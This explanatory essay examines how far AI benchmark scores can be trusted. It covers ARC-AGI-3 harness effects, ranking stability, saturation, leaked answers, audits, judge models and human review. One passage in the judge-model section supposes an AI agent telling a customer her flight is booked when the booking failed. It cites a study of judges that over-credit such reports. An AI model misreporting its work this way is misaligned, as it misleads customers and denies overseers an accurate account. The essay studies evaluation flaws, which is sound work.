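ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher for using fewer actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

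The scores differ because ARC Prize used two *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to a game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
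|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two top scores come from different levels of effort, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. At high effort, changing the harness added 45 points. The model did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9 per cent was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

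Each score therefore depends on a hidden judgement about whether we are testing a model alone or with its maker's memory system. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because they all face the same conditions. But someone who pays to use Astra will probably use OpenAI's features with it. The people who played these games could also remember their earlier moves, so it isn't obvious that the adapter gives the model an unfair advantage. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

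Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a huge improvement. In July, OpenAI had already complained that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official 30.16. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

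ARC Prize also compared Astra with people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Including players who didn't finish would probably make Astra's lead bigger.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone, but doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which many jobs lack.

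### Why rankings may survive when scores don't

The best defence of benchmarks is that people often need to know only which model is better. If a test inflates every model's score by ten points, the scores are wrong but the ranking is still correct. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt similarly argues that rankings are more reliable than scores.

Some of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph. Researchers had competed on the same test images for years, so their models might have adapted to the quirks of those images. To check, Recht and colleagues tested models on new images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). One version of the new test counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. On that version, the 11 leading models scored 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower than on the original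 test, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

Similarly, Scale AI reported that the four models leading on SWE-bench Verified also led on the newer SWE-bench Pro, though with much lower scores. Desai and colleagues' finding about reasoning and knowledge also supports the view that benchmark scores still measure ability, since tests that rank models in much the same order are at least unlikely to be measuring pure chance.

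Rankings are less reliable when a problem affects some models more than others. If one company's model was trained on the test answers and its rival's wasn't, the order may be wrong. The format of a test can also change the order. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier project, for the three models that both had tested. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, probably because the two projects used different answer formats on those four. Three models are too few to show how common this is, but we can't assume from ImageNet that rankings of language models are reliable.

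A ranking may be enough for a customer choosing between two coding assistants, but a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has to know what the model can do. A model ranked second can still be dangerous. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions of this kind, so errors in the scores matter even when they leave the order unchanged.

*Saturation*, when the top models' scores are so close together that a test can barely separate them, also makes rankings less useful. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated. But a benchmark can become saturated because models have learned to do what it tests, just as a whole class can get full marks in addition because the pupils have learned to add. In that case, the next step is a harder test.

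Critics can therefore conclude too much from a benchmark's flaws. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level general AI is impossible, and use the SWE-bench Verified audit to reject benchmark scores as evidence against that claim. The leaked answers support their case. But most of the flawed tests in the audit rejected good solutions or checked for things nobody had asked for, which makes models look worse than they are. They also note that scores fell from above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified to about 23 on SWE-bench Pro, though they admit the newer test was harder. Scores on SWE-bench Pro have since passed 80 per cent, so the initial drop is weak evidence of what models can't do.

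### Which remedies work?

New questions reduce leaks. OpenAI also looked for leaked answers in SWE-bench Pro and found far fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. No model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But new questions can still be bad, as the later audit of SWE-bench Pro showed. They also don't stay hard for long. In the study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 42.9 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old.

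Keeping questions private gives more protection. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, also regularly add questions from recent sources. As with other secret criteria, though, outsiders can't check private questions. OpenAI could inspect the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they were public. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a company from testing many versions and publishing its best score, as happened on Chatbot Arena.

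Audits have the strongest evidence because they found specific faults that anyone can check. But one round isn't enough. Three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 were flawed. The faults became easier to find once strong models kept failing the same problems. Auditors who examine only failures will miss tests that are too lax, so they should also examine a sample of passes.

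Judge models are cheaper than people and can mark answers that have no single correct form, but the evidence that they measure the intended ability is much weaker. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Two benchmarks that both used an AI judge tended to rank models alike, and sharing a judge predicted this better than being labelled as tests of the same ability. This suggests that the scores partly reflect judge models' preferences, although some of the effect may come from the open-ended questions that need a judge.

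Judges can also mistake a confident report for a finished job. An AI agent might tell a customer it has booked her flight when the booking failed. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, found that a judge with general instructions passed 17.3 per cent of failed attempts at customer-service tasks. A judge whose instructions they had developed from attempts with known outcomes passed 11.5 per cent. The idea is promising, but the difference is only three attempts, and they used only one small model. Where possible, it is safer to have a program check whether the booking exists.

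Human review can catch problems that automated tests miss, such as working code that nobody could maintain. In work from 2025 and 2026, METR had programmers review AI-written code that had passed its tests, and they considered much of it unfit to merge. OpenAI also recommends human graders and cites its GDPval benchmark, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results. OpenAI admits that this approach takes a lot of resources. Reviewers also disagree, as the engineers and the AI-assisted review did over SWE-bench Pro, and people can reward an answer for being pleasant to read, as voters on Chatbot Arena have done.

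A cheaper option is to keep the automated test and have people check a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of 1,000 coding tasks. Experienced programmers review 50 of the passes and 50 of the failures, and find that 10 of the passes are unusable and five of the failures are usable. If those rates hold across all the tasks, 640 of the 800 passes and 20 of the 200 failures are usable, for an estimated total of 66 per cent. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 10 points. The developer can publish the reviewers' reasons with the estimate, so that customers can see where they would have judged the code differently.
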